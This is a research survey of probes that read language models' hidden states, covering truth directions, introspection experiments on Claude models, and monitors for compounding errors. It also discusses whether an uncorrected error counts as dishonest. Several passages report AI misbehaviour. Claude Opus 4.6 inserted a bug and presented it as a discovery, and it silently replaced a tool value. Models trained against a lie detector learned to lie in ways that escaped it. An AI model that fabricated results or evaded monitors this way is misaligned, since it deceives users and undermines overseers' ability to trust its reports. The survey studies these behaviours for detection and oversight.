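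Truth directions may shift partly because of how models learn them. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a small one-layer model that learns such a direction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Telling them apart helps the model predict the text. A direction learned this way should be sensitive to the surrounding text. But this mechanism alone would probably make the model expect false statements more on every subject, so it does not explain why Gemma's readings inverted on only one topic.

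As with contaminated agent steps, researchers could test whether Gemma still represents the truth about chakras by training a probe on both conditions. They would train it on topic questions from many conversations, both before and after the model starts making false claims, and then apply it to a new conversation on another subject. If the probe ranked right answers above wrong ones at both points, a change of belief would be much less plausible. If it failed, the model might have changed its belief, or the information might be in a form that no linear probe can read.

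Behaviour could help to distinguish a changed belief from a role. After the chakras conversation, researchers could ask Gemma to write an answer key for a medical exam, which depends on the same facts but doesn't call for the character. The conversation should affect the key only if Gemma's beliefs have changed. However, the request might itself change what the model represents, a concern Lampinen and colleagues also raise about their own questions.

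Tran's results partly test this for Qwen2.5-7B. Tran applied the probe and also asked the model to judge whether its answer was true, recording the probability it gave to "true". For answers that stayed wrong after the user asked again, this probability rose by only 0.012, while the probe's score rose by 0.38. If the model had become more convinced of its answers, the probability should have risen more, unless it was already near its maximum. This is evidence that the probe failed rather than that the model's belief changed. In Gemma, the model's answers changed along with the probe's readings, so the explanation there may be different.

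### Why stable general facts matter

A misleading probe is harder to notice when it still reads general facts correctly. If a conversation disrupted all of a probe's readings, an operator could detect this by inserting a few questions with known answers. Burns and colleagues' method, which finds a direction without labels, would often have failed this check, because after a conversation it frequently did worse than chance on general facts too. Lampinen and colleagues' probe would have passed, ranking answers about sound in a vacuum correctly while scoring false claims about chakras as true.

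This is a particular problem for detecting a single false claim. An operator would normally set the alarm threshold using general facts and expect false claims to score below it. But later statements connected to the earlier claim are the most likely to compound the error, and their scores are also the most likely to invert. An unrelated error in the same conversation, such as a wrong date, might still be detectable.

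It is unclear how much text such an inversion takes. In the conversations about consciousness and chakras, a false position builds up over several exchanges, whereas GPT-4's claim that 9677 is not prime is a single statement. Tran's results suggest that one further exchange can raise the score of a wrong answer, but reliably in only two of the models.

Control questions would be more informative if they were close to the suspect claim. For the answer about 9677, an operator could test the probe on statements such as "9677 is divisible by 7" or "13 × 745 is 9685", which a calculator can check. If the probe ranks these wrongly when the model's answer is in the context, its score for the false factorisation is also unreliable. For most factual claims, however, finding nearby statements with known answers takes about as much work as checking the claim itself.

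## Claude models judging their own earlier output

The hidden-state experiments so far used open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Only Anthropic can read the hidden states of its commercial Claude models, and it has published several experiments on how these models judge text in their own turn. The most relevant one, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), tested whether Claude can tell a word it chose from a word that someone else inserted into its response.

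### Disowning a prefilled word

In Lindsey's experiment, the prompt gives the model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asks for the first word that comes to mind. Lindsey prefills an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, then has the user ask whether the model meant to say it or whether it was an accident. Claude usually replies, correctly, that it was an accident.

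The model could reach this verdict by rereading the sentence and working out afresh what it would have said. Or it could consult hidden states from before the word, which already contain a prediction of its answer. To find out, Lindsey changed those earlier hidden states and left the text alone. He first calculated a direction for each word:

v_bread = h("Tell me about bread") − average h("Tell me about …") for 100 other words

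Here h is the hidden state just before the model's reply. He then added this direction to the hidden states at the sentence's tokens, a kind of steering he calls concept injection. When he injected "bread" before the prefilled "bread", Claude more often claimed it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

Lindsey measured how often the models disowned the word across 50 random sentence-word pairs. Injecting the matching concept reduced this rate most in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, and by less in many of the others. He measured the reduction against the lower of two baseline rates, one with no injection and one with an unrelated concept injected, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the model. But he took each model's largest reduction across many layers and injection strengths, which probably exaggerates the effect.

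Injecting the concept during the user's follow-up question, after the prefilled word, did not have a similar effect. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still repeat the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten what it read.

These controls show that the verdict depends on earlier hidden states, but they don't fully establish that Claude uses a stored intention. A fresh calculation would also draw on the sentence's altered states, so "bread" would be a natural answer if those states contain it. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between the two accounts.

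On either account, the model checks whether the word matches what it was going to say, not whether the word is true. "Bread" is not a false answer to a question about what comes to mind. The signal after Gemma's answers, by contrast, predicts whether the model will call a factual answer correct. When GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime, it had presumably predicted that answer, so a check against its earlier intention would not have flagged it. Such a check could catch an unlikely word picked by random sampling, but not an error the model had predicted.

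This may help explain why the models in Wu and colleagues' study recognised inserted errors so much better than their own. An inserted error usually conflicts with the model's prediction, while the model's own error usually agrees with it. Researchers could test this explanation by injecting the wrong number into the hidden states before an inserted error. If the model then recognised the error less often, that would show it had been relying on the conflict with its prediction.

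### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey also asked the models directly about their hidden states. He told them that he would inject a "thought" in half of the trials, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect something before it named the injected concept, because injection tends to make a model mention the concept anyway. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the commercial models never claimed to detect one. Injection also didn't make the models answer "yes" to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

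Injection worked best for this task at a layer about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1. Injection at that layer did not affect whether the model disowned a prefilled word. The best layer for that was just past halfway. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms, so success at one is weak evidence about the other.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the detection test on two large open models, using 821 concepts. The table gives the rates at the best layer for each measure, as a share of coherent replies.

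| Model | Detected an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The models therefore detected an injection much more often than they identified the injected concept. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses, whatever the researchers had injected. It was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models register that something is unusual without registering what it is, and that steering accounts for most of the correct guesses.

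A general readiness to say "yes" explains part of the effect, but not all of it. At many layers, the models were just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that they had. Even at a layer where Qwen did not show this problem, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. At such layers, however, these rates stayed below the rate at which the models said they had received an injection themselves.

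Even when the models denied detecting anything, their hidden states often suggested that they had. Lederman and Mahowald converted the hidden states of intermediate layers directly into word probabilities. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection, but later layers reduced it. On unrelated questions, injection lowered the ratio. This resembles silent knowledge, although a ratio that starts very small can rise a thousandfold and still favour "no".

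In another version of the test, the researchers replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the concept itself, such as "Bread". Without an injection, neither model ever claimed to detect one. With an injection, the replacement raised Qwen's correct identifications by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detections by up to 11.4 points. The models apparently used the visible text to guess the injected concept.

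If models register their own errors in the same unspecific way, they might detect that something is wrong without identifying which claim is false. That would be enough to trigger a recheck but not to correct the error. However, an injected concept is a disturbance that models never encounter in training, and a factual error may not produce a comparable signal.

### Writing an answer the model has rejected

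During training, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes kept writing an answer that its reasoning had rejected. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model calls this "answer thrashing". In one transcript, the model repeatedly calculates the area of a triangle as 24, which is correct, but keeps writing 48. It writes, "I keep writing 48 by accident." At the end, it derives 24 again but gives 48 as its final answer.

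The answer key used in training was wrong, so the model had earned more reward for answering 48. Anthropic traced the 48 to an internal feature that promotes writing "48" and was already active while the model read the problem. The researchers also used an activation oracle, which describes hidden states in words. Its description of one token in the problem included "the standard answer is 48".

The model was prepared to write 48 before it began to calculate, so the answer was apparently no accident. A check of whether the model had earlier intended to write 48 might even have passed it, although the calculation showed it was wrong. The case shows that a model can correctly judge an answer to be wrong, say so openly and still give it. The verdict is not unspoken, since the model repeatedly writes that 48 is wrong, and this is not snowballing, since nothing in the transcript builds on 48.

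The internal evidence of distress or error is harder to interpret. A feature linked to self-deprecating admissions of mistakes was active in many of these transcripts, but it may only reflect the wording, since the transcripts contain such admissions. A panic feature was also active in many long chains of reasoning that expressed no distress. Anthropic did not see answer thrashing in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect it to be common outside training.

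### Reading words the model does not write

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that can reveal verdicts a Claude model does not write down. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, turns a hidden state into a ranked list of words that the model is inclined to write, now or later. For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes in the hidden state affect the last layer's states at the same token and later ones. Averaging these effects over 1,000 texts gives a matrix J, and the words' scores are then, leaving out a rescaling step:

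scores = W J h

Here W is the matrix the model uses to turn its last hidden state into word scores. Unlike a linear probe, the J-lens needs no labelled examples, but someone has to interpret the words it lists. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the example of code with a bug that nobody has pointed out. As Claude reads the code, the J-lens list contains "ERROR". This is an unspoken judgment about an error, but Claude did not write the code.

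Results from the lens also suggest why a probe might find information that a model doesn't report. The researchers split the representation of a concept into a part made up of J-lens directions, which accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped one part of the concept's representation for that of another concept before it answered. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-lens part, compared with 5% for the remainder. A linear probe can use either part, so it could read an error signal that lies mostly in the remainder, even though the model would have trouble putting that signal into words. The researchers did not test this for error signals.

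Researchers tested how Sonnet 4.5 reacts to statements in its own turn. They asked it to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap, and then prefilled its answer with the option it had rejected. Just after the prefilled choice, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens list, much more so than when the prefill matched the model's preference. Yet the model argued for the prefilled option in 88% of cases and ended its turn in 11%.

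When the researchers instead prefilled a false statement, such as a wrong capital city, or an obviously wrong choice for another person, Sonnet 4.5 argued for it only 3% of the time. Otherwise, it nearly always corrected itself or ended its turn. Words such as "false" and "although" still appeared in the list, but "BUT" was much weaker. The unspoken objection was therefore mainly to choices the model did not prefer.

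The 3% doesn't measure how often Claude snowballs, because the errors were obvious and the model had not made them. The result also counts ended turns together with corrections, although a model that stops leaves the false statement in place. Forcing the model to continue, as Yang and Jia did, would avoid this problem.

Gemma's truth readings inverted in some conversations, perhaps because it had adopted a role. When Sonnet 4.5 played a character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly at the start of its turn. They also did so when the assistant had gradually drifted from its usual behaviour, but not in ordinary conversations. A model may therefore keep an internal marker that it is playing a role, even if a truth probe would score the role's claims as true. However, another model had written the drifting conversations, so the marker could partly reflect unfamiliar text. Applying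 a truth probe and the J-lens to the same conversation would be a better test.

The J-lens may also show the model reacting to a failure that is invisible in its text. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about a concept while it copied a sentence, but the concept appeared in the J-lens list in nearly every trial. A word beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials, compared with 17% for the base model, which was not trained as an assistant. Anthropic's summary says that Claude "seems to notice when its control fails". The paper's interpretation is more cautious because the words might be a response to the instruction itself, and the model succeeded too rarely to provide many successful trials for comparison.

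### Fabrications in the model's own work

Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 before its release include cases closer to snowballing. In one, the model was asked to find a bug in some software, failed, and then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the J-lens list as the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared at the word "add", before its text contained any word suggesting deception. In another, a tool returned a wrong value, and the model used the right one without mentioning the change. "Secret" appeared in the list immediately after the tool's error.

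In the invented bug case, the model made the false claim itself, and its hidden state appears to mark the claim as fake. But the model made the claim deliberately, so it did not discover a mistake afterwards. These are also individual cases, which can't show how often the same words appear during honest work.

A larger experiment tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would admit to such a fabrication. The researchers placed it in 27 long agent runs in which the agent had invented a bug, and asked for a short progress report. A language model graded each report from 0, for an open admission, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The reports averaged 0.25. The researchers then trained Haiku to write reflections on honesty and other principles when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. After this training, which did not include progress reports, the average fell to 0.07.

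Removing the J-lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the original model's at 0.25. These directions therefore account for most of the improvement, but they represent ideas such as honesty and reflection rather than a judgement that the bug is fake. The training probably made Haiku more willing to disclose the fabrication, but the experiment provides no evidence that Haiku became better at recognising it.

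## Catching and stopping compounding errors from the inside

To stop an error from compounding, a monitor has to read the model's hidden states as the model writes. It should flag the first false claim before later text relies on it, and keep flagging as long as the text depends on that claim. It also has to raise few false alarms, because each one needlessly interrupts an answer.

False alarms are hard to avoid because most steps are correct. A monitor might flag 60% of wrong steps, about the rate the can_next probe achieved on a model's own first mistakes, and only 1% of correct ones. If 1 step in 100 is wrong, then in 10,000 steps the monitor flags 60 of the 100 wrong steps and 99 of the 9,900 correct ones, so only 60 of its 159 alarms, or 38%, are real. A chain of 50 correct steps would have about a 40% chance of triggering at least one alarm, assuming the alarms are independent. For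 90% of alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about 1 in 1,500 correct steps while still flagging 60% of wrong ones.

The same monitor can therefore perform well on error-prone text and poorly on reliable text. In Prasad and colleagues' training method, probes run on Gemma's long factual answers flagged 56% of the false claims, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false. False claims are common in such answers. In Chakrabarti's tests on questions from the same collection, about 31% of Qwen3-14B's claims were unsupported. If 30% of Gemma's claims were false, the probes must have flagged about 4% of the true ones. If they flagged false and true claims at the same rates in text where only 1% of claims were false, just 12% of the flagged claims would be false.

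### Following an error through long reasoning

A step can introduce no new mistakes and still be wrong because of an earlier one. For example, a model might write that 7 × 8 is 54 and then correctly double 54 to get 108. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) separates new errors from inherited ones by giving each sentence two scores. The step score estimates whether the sentence itself introduces something wrong or unsupported. The prefix score estimates whether wrong premises have come to dominate the reasoning so far. In the example, the step score should fall when the model doubles 54, while the prefix score stays high.

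Claude 4.5 labelled over 200,000 sentences of reasoning from three models. The probes take a weighted average of the hidden states in each sentence, with the last token weighted about 2.7 times as much as the first. The prefix probe also takes the step score as input. The table shows the results, with the prefix score taken at the end of the reasoning.

| Model | Final answers labelled wrong | Step score, AUROC | Prefix score, AUROC | Prefix score, accuracy |
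|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.5% | 0.878 | 0.727 | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.6% | 0.867 | 0.811 | 76.1% |
| Llama 8B distilled from R1 | 48.3% | 0.933 | 0.922 | 87.5% |

For Llama, the 78% accuracy is only a small improvement over the roughly 73% that a monitor would get by calling every chain wrong. The prefix score was much more informative for the distilled reasoning model.

Early errors matter most for stopping compounding errors, but the step probe missed most of them. It caught only 31% to 34% of wrong sentences in the first third of Llama's reasoning, compared with over 80% in the last third. It caught more in the last third because it gave higher scores to both wrong and right sentences. Its AUROC fell from about 0.89 to 0.82, so it became worse at telling them apart. The reported accuracy, precision and recall for the last third imply that more than half of those sentences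 were wrong and that the probe flagged about a third of the right ones.

The paper reports a precision of about 0.75 throughout, but for early sentences this conflicts with its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. An F1 below 0.35 would require a precision of about 0.4 or less, so early alarms may have been less reliable than reported.

The prefix score comes closer to meeting the requirement that a monitor keep flagging. In the example chains, it rose quickly after an error and fell only after several corrective sentences, whereas the step score dropped as soon as the model corrected itself. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that a hallucinated state is hard to leave. However, their training method encourages the pattern by adding this penalty at each sentence:

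penalty = [max(0, step score − prefix score)]² × (step score)²

If the step score is 0.9 and the prefix score is 0.4, the penalty is 0.5² × 0.9², or about 0.20. If the step score is 0.1 and the prefix score is 0.8, the penalty is zero. The penalty therefore pushes the prefix score up after an error, but only the labels push it down after a correction. A slow decline is also a problem in practice, because the monitor keeps flagging correct sentences after the model has repaired its mistake.

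### Finding the step where recovery is lost

Reasoning models correct some of their own errors, so a monitor doesn't have to act on every one. The errors that matter most are those after which the model no longer reaches the right answer. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested whether probes can find where such errors occur in the reasoning of Qwen3 4B and 8B on hard mathematics problems.

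They let the model continue many times from different points in a chain and counted how often it reached the right answer. If V_t is the success rate from step t, the best rate still to come is:

V*_t = the highest V at step t or any later step

Recovery is lost at the first step where V*_t is 0.1 or less. Suppose that eight continuations from each of six successive points give 5, 4, 0, 2, 0 and 0 right answers. Recovery is lost at the fifth point rather than the third, because two of the eight continuations from the fourth point still succeeded.

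The paper divides wrong reasoning chains into three kinds. In a capability gap, the model almost never succeeds, even from the start. In a near miss, it could still have succeeded from every point tested. In a PIT, the model can reach the right answer at first but no longer can after some point in the chain. Snowballing would be one way to produce a PIT.

They first trained a probe to predict whether a chain's final answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models, only slightly better than the 0.78 and 0.77 of a classifier that used eleven features of the text. Among the 8B model's wrong chains, the probe rated 81% of PITs as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of near misses. It therefore missed a larger share of the chains that were past recovery than of those that another attempt could have saved. These miss rates depend on the 0.5 cutoff. Because most chains were right,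 even a well-calibrated probe can score many wrong ones above 0.5.

The ordering also depends on how the researchers trained the probe. Given a random PIT and a random near miss from the 8B model, the first probe, trained only on final answers, rated the PIT more likely to be right 76% of the time. A probe trained on the success rates of continuations did so only 40% of the time, using the same hidden states. The hidden states therefore contain some information about whether recovery is still possible, which the first probe does not use well.

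Finding the exact step at which recovery was lost proved harder. On average, this happened about 70% of the way through the chain for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model, so the researchers compared their probes with a rule that always guesses a step at a fixed fraction of the chain's length. On 2,289 PITs from the 4B model, a probe trained to point to the step never beat this rule in ten runs, even though it had access to the completed chain. Averaging five such probes gave a small advantage with one of two training settings. For the 8B model, the only probe tested did worse than the rule in all five runs.

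The information may still be present despite this result. The researchers estimated each success rate from at most 16 continuations, so many of the labels may be off by a step or more. For about half of the chains, they also took the hidden state for the final step from a token in an earlier step. The target may also be part of the problem. The best reachable success rate was usually already low just before recovery was lost, so in many chains no single step caused the whole decline.

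V*_t is also hard to use in a live monitor because it depends on text the model has not written yet. The current success rate, V_t, does not depend on future text, and a sharp fall in it would be enough reason to intervene. But probes trained to estimate V_t had a higher average error than a constant guess of zero.

Sampling continuations is more reliable but takes more computation. A search over stored success rates found the step to within two places in 80% of PITs, checking an average of 6.6 points per chain. Sampling at least four continuations from each point would add over 26 attempts per chain. The stored success rates also defined the right answer, so a search using fresh continuations would probably match it less well.

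### Confident text after a fabrication

A monitor could use the model's output probabilities instead of its hidden states, but the probabilities become less informative just when errors begin to compound. Chakrabarti found that next-token uncertainty fell rapidly after a fabrication, and also measured semantic entropy, which is high when several sampled answers differ in meaning. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run. The follow-on claims also outnumbered the first claims, 10,900 to 2,858.

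This comparison covers only unsupported claims. Semantic entropy may also fall for supported claims later in an answer, since more context leaves fewer ways to continue. A monitor could then still separate the two kinds of claim by using a lower cutoff for later text. Semantic entropy and next-token uncertainty are both computed from the model's output, so neither measurement shows how well a probe on hidden states would work.

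Chakrabarti's intervention provides better evidence that later errors are avoidable. It runs a stronger model alongside the first and compares the probabilities that the two give to each possible next token x:

δ(x) = ln p_model(x) − ln p_stronger(x)

A token's δ is the natural log of the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the stronger model. If the model gives a token a probability of 20% and the stronger model gives it 0.2%, δ is ln 100, or about 4.6. Where the models diverge enough, the intervention makes tokens whose δ is far from the average less likely, while keeping the average δ constant. It therefore tends to remove tokens that have a very low probability under the stronger model.

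This lowered the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models, at the best setting for each. Intervening only between a fabrication and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the second fabrications. The first false claim was still in the context, so it had not made the next one inevitable. The stronger model decided when to intervene and guided the choice of words, so Chakrabarti treats the result as an upper limit on what a method without such a model could achieve.

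### Where to act on an alarm

Regenerating a flagged step can remove the false claim from the context so that later text doesn't build on it, but the probe has to flag the error promptly. If the flag comes three sentences late, the regenerated sentence still follows the false one. Even when Ye and colleagues checked every sentence as the model wrote it, regenerating the flagged ones ("retry upon regret") raised accuracy by only two percentage points, because the probe missed too many errors.

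Steering leaves the text in place and changes how the model continues from it. A false alarm can be harmful, since steering Llama towards "false" in Yang and Jia's work led it to reject right answers almost as readily as wrong ones. Steering also requires a direction that still has the same meaning after a long conversation.

Pushing a model towards the right answer requires even more information. Mehrafarin and Konstas needed to know the answer to select the hidden states they used to build their directions. But on the same tasks, a linear probe could predict which states would lead to the right answer, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. A system might therefore choose the states without knowing the answer. The researchers leave predicting the directions to later work.

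A model asked to revise a claim can reconsider it in words, and can retract it if it does not know the right answer. With the best of 32 attempts per claim, the Gemma model trained by Prasad and colleagues corrected 22% of the false claims that the monitor detected, retracted 36%, and mishandled the remaining 42%. Since the monitor detected only 56% of false claims, the model corrected about 12% of all false claims and retracted about 20%.

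### When detection does not lead to repair

In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) measured the gap between detecting errors and repairing them by having a model ask questions about its own unfinished reasoning. A small neural network used the model's hidden state before and after each question to predict how often continuations would reach the right answer. If any of several sampled questions led to a prediction of 0.6 or less, the model asked a "teacher", usually another copy of itself, the most promising question. It then rewrote the current step after seeing the teacher's answer.

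The predictions were useful. In the most selective version, a separate model that grades reasoning steps first picked out weak ones, and the gate then decided whether to intervene. About 51% of the interventions fell on problems that the model had originally got wrong, compared with 21% when the researchers intervened almost everywhere. (The second figure comes from only one of the three sets of mathematics problems, so the comparison is rough.)

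The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after the selective interventions. The researchers grouped the problems by how many of the model's five original answers agreed.

| Original answers in agreement | Right at first: problems | Change | Wrong at first: problems | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 or fewer | 30 | +4.7 | 168 | +5.6 |
| 3 of 5 | 39 | +2.6 | 45 | +6.2 |
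| 4 of 5 | 58 | −5.5 | 36 | +8.3 |
| 5 of 5 | 135 | −13.8 | 28 | +19.3 |

Averaged over the groups, accuracy rose by 7.4 points on problems the model had got wrong and fell by 7.4 points on those it had got right. The two effects nearly cancelled, leaving a gain of 0.2 points per intervention. In general, if P is the share of alarms that are real, g the gain from a real alarm and l the loss from a false one, the average effect is:

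effect = P × g − (1 − P) × l

When g and l are equal, intervening helps only if more than half of the alarms are real. The monitor in the earlier example was much better than chance, but its P was only 38%, so with the same gains and losses, each intervention would lower accuracy by about 1.8 points on average.

The questions themselves caused only part of the measured changes in accuracy. Simply solving the problems again would produce some of the same changes, because accuracy can only fall in a group where every answer was correct and can only rise in one where every answer was wrong.

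Many interventions also replaced one wrong answer with another. In the group of 168 wrongly answered problems with the least agreement, the model changed its answer on 136, but accuracy rose by only 5.6 points. A signal that an answer is probably wrong doesn't show which other answer is right. Luo and colleagues suggest that the question also expresses doubt, which leads the model to abandon correct answers.

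When Qwen3-14B, a more knowledgeable teacher, answered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's questions at fixed intervals, the smaller model did worse than when it answered its own questions. Qwen3-14B helped slightly when it intervened selectively. Both the timing and the content of an intervention therefore seem to matter.

Repairing flagged errors brings a larger net benefit when the repair itself rarely does harm, as when Sun and colleagues had a model redo flagged arithmetic steps. If the rate of harm, l, is close to zero, even an imprecise monitor improves accuracy, and false alarms only add computation.

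### Training on probe scores

Using probe scores as a training reward could teach a model to handle errors better, but it also rewards any text to which the probe wrongly gives a good score. Models have learned to correct errors in some experiments and to evade the probe in others.

Prasad and colleagues found no sign of evasion over 360 training steps. The reward probes read the original Gemma model, which stayed frozen while training updated a copy, so changes to the copy's hidden states could not raise the reward unless they also changed its text. The reward also depended on the frozen model's judgment of whether the repair was clear and on topic.

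Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as an outside judge, rated a larger share of repairs successful as training went on, which suggests that the copy had not merely learned to fool the probes. The trained model also made as many factual claims per answer as before, so it had not reduced its errors by saying less. But Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, so a mistake common to its labels and its judgments could have gone unnoticed. The researchers audited the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

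Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. Repairs chosen using the probes also succeeded more often than those chosen using the model's own written ratings, by nearly 15 percentage points when there were 256 attempts to choose from.

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same safeguard when training a model to generate tasks, with a probe that reads each task through a frozen reference model. It also points out that a probe can classify examples well and still make a poor reward. If the probe gives nearly the same score to everything the model currently writes, the model has almost nothing to learn from, a problem PAIR's reward also had.

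Even if the model that the probe reads is frozen, the trained model can still find wording that the probe misjudges. Cundy and Gleave (2025) observed this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using a lie detector based on the original model's hidden states. The detector helped label answers for training, and the labels generally ranked a lie above the truth if the detector missed it. When the detector missed many lies and the model could explore by generating its own answers, the model learned to lie in ways that escaped detection, in over 85% of its answers. It stayed mostly honest when the detector caught nearly all lies or when training kept it close to an honest reference model. It also lied much less when it learned from a fixed set of answers.

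The difference in incentives may explain the opposite outcomes. In the lie-detector experiment, a successful lie earned more reward than the truth, so evasion was the best strategy whenever the model could find it. In the Gemma experiment, a false repair that fooled the probes earned no more than a good one, and the model could often produce a good one. Evasion would become more attractive for errors that the model cannot fix and that its reward discourages it from retracting, or if training continued for much longer. PAIR's scores already diverged from task success at a higher learning rate.

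One precaution is to keep some probes out of training. Prasad and colleagues never trained the model against the probes that flag doubtful claims. Cundy and Gleave likewise recommend a separate monitor to check whether the model has adapted to the detector used for labelling. In one of their deceptive models, most lies scored below the detector's cutoff, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower cutoff would have caught more of those lies but also flagged more truthful answers.

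## Whether leaving a registered error uncorrected is dishonest

Suppose a user asks for a politician born in New York City, and the model names Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago, then writes her biography. A probe applied just after the name classifies the answer as wrong, but the biography never corrects it. Whether the model is dishonest depends on what counts as a lie, whether the probe's reading reflects a belief, and what the biography asserts.

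### Lies, mistakes and failures to retract

According to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The model would be lying if it believed that Clinton was born in Chicago and wrote that she was born in New York City to make the user believe it. But according to *Lying and Deception*, several philosophers now argue that a lie doesn't require an intention to deceive.

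In a sincere error, the speaker believes the false statement. If the model represents Clinton as born in New York City while it writes, its error is sincere, even if it would answer correctly in a new chat. Most people don't seem to think a statement breaks the rules just by being false. Kneer and Marsili, in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, reviewed experiments on this and found no expectation that speakers make only true assertions.

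Someone can also say something without caring whether it is true, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. The model would fit this description if it wrote the same biography regardless of what its internal state represented about Clinton's birthplace.

A model can leave an error uncorrected without saying anything else false. If the biography says only that Clinton was a senator and Secretary of State, every sentence in it is true, but the user still has a wrong answer. The 2008 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry holds that nobody can lie by omission, because a lie requires a statement. The omission might still be deceptive, but philosophers disagree about whether keeping someone from a true belief counts as deception.

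| Reading after the name | What the biography does | Description |
|---|---|---|
| True | Repeats that she was born in New York City | Sincere error |
| False | Repeats it to convince the user | Lie |
| False | Never mentions her birthplace | Failure to retract |
| Either, with no effect on the text | Repeats it or leaves it out | Indifference to truth |

*Nevermind*, a chapter on retraction as a speech act, describes retracting as the cooperative thing to do when speakers realise that what they said is untrue, even though it takes effort and they lose some face. On this account, the duty to retract begins when the speaker realises the mistake, so a model's error signal creates that duty only if having the signal counts as realising the mistake.

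### The argument for dishonesty

The case against the model has four steps:

1. The error signal represents the claim as false.
2. This representation is the model's belief.
3. The continuation asserts the claim.
4. The model could have written something else.

The best support for the first step is that probes trained to separate right from wrong answers also find directions that affect behaviour. When Yang and Jia steered models towards "false", the models retracted far more answers.

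A probe can learn any property that matches its labels. In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on LLaMA 30B. The probes did well on statements such as "The earth orbits the sun", but five of six did worse than chance on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding 550 negated statements about companies to the training data did not fix the problem for negated scientific facts. The probes could have learned, for example, to detect whether a sentence is commonly believed, which usually coincides with whether it is true.

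In the Clinton example, the probe might be detecting low confidence, a readiness to withdraw the answer or a forecast of failure. None of these represents the claim as false. A person who keeps an answer despite some doubts is not lying, so the first step needs evidence that the model registers the answer as false rather than merely doubtful.

### When a reading counts as a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) disputes some critics' argument that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts text. The paper argues that a system's goal doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but they still track the truth in some areas. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

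They propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, all of which are matters of degree:

- **Accuracy:** the readings are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** the readings are logically consistent and survive rewording. If "Clinton was born in Chicago" scores as true, "Clinton was not born in Chicago" should score as false.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading works across different subjects.
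- **Use:** the model uses the representation as a belief when it produces text.

No single criterion is enough to show that a model registers an answer as false. Burns and colleagues search for a direction that gives consistent readings for a statement and its negation. On LLaMA 30B, Levinstein and Herrmann found directions that were very consistent but only 50% to 57% accurate, when guessing would be 50% accurate.

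The error signals in earlier sections best meet the criterion of use, as the steering results show. Accuracy is harder to judge, because the reading after Gemma's answers followed the model's verdict much more closely than the truth, but a false belief is still a belief. The uniformity results are weaker, since neither Gemma's verdict probe nor Lu's correctness directions transferred reliably to new material. The retraction experiments have no reported test of coherence, such as comparing the readings for a claim and its negation.

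The more recent *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied the four criteria, with results more favourable to belief. Accuracy was strong in large models, steering reliably changed behaviour, and training probes on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. This is good evidence that models can have belief-like states, but it doesn't establish that the signal after a model's own wrong answer is one.

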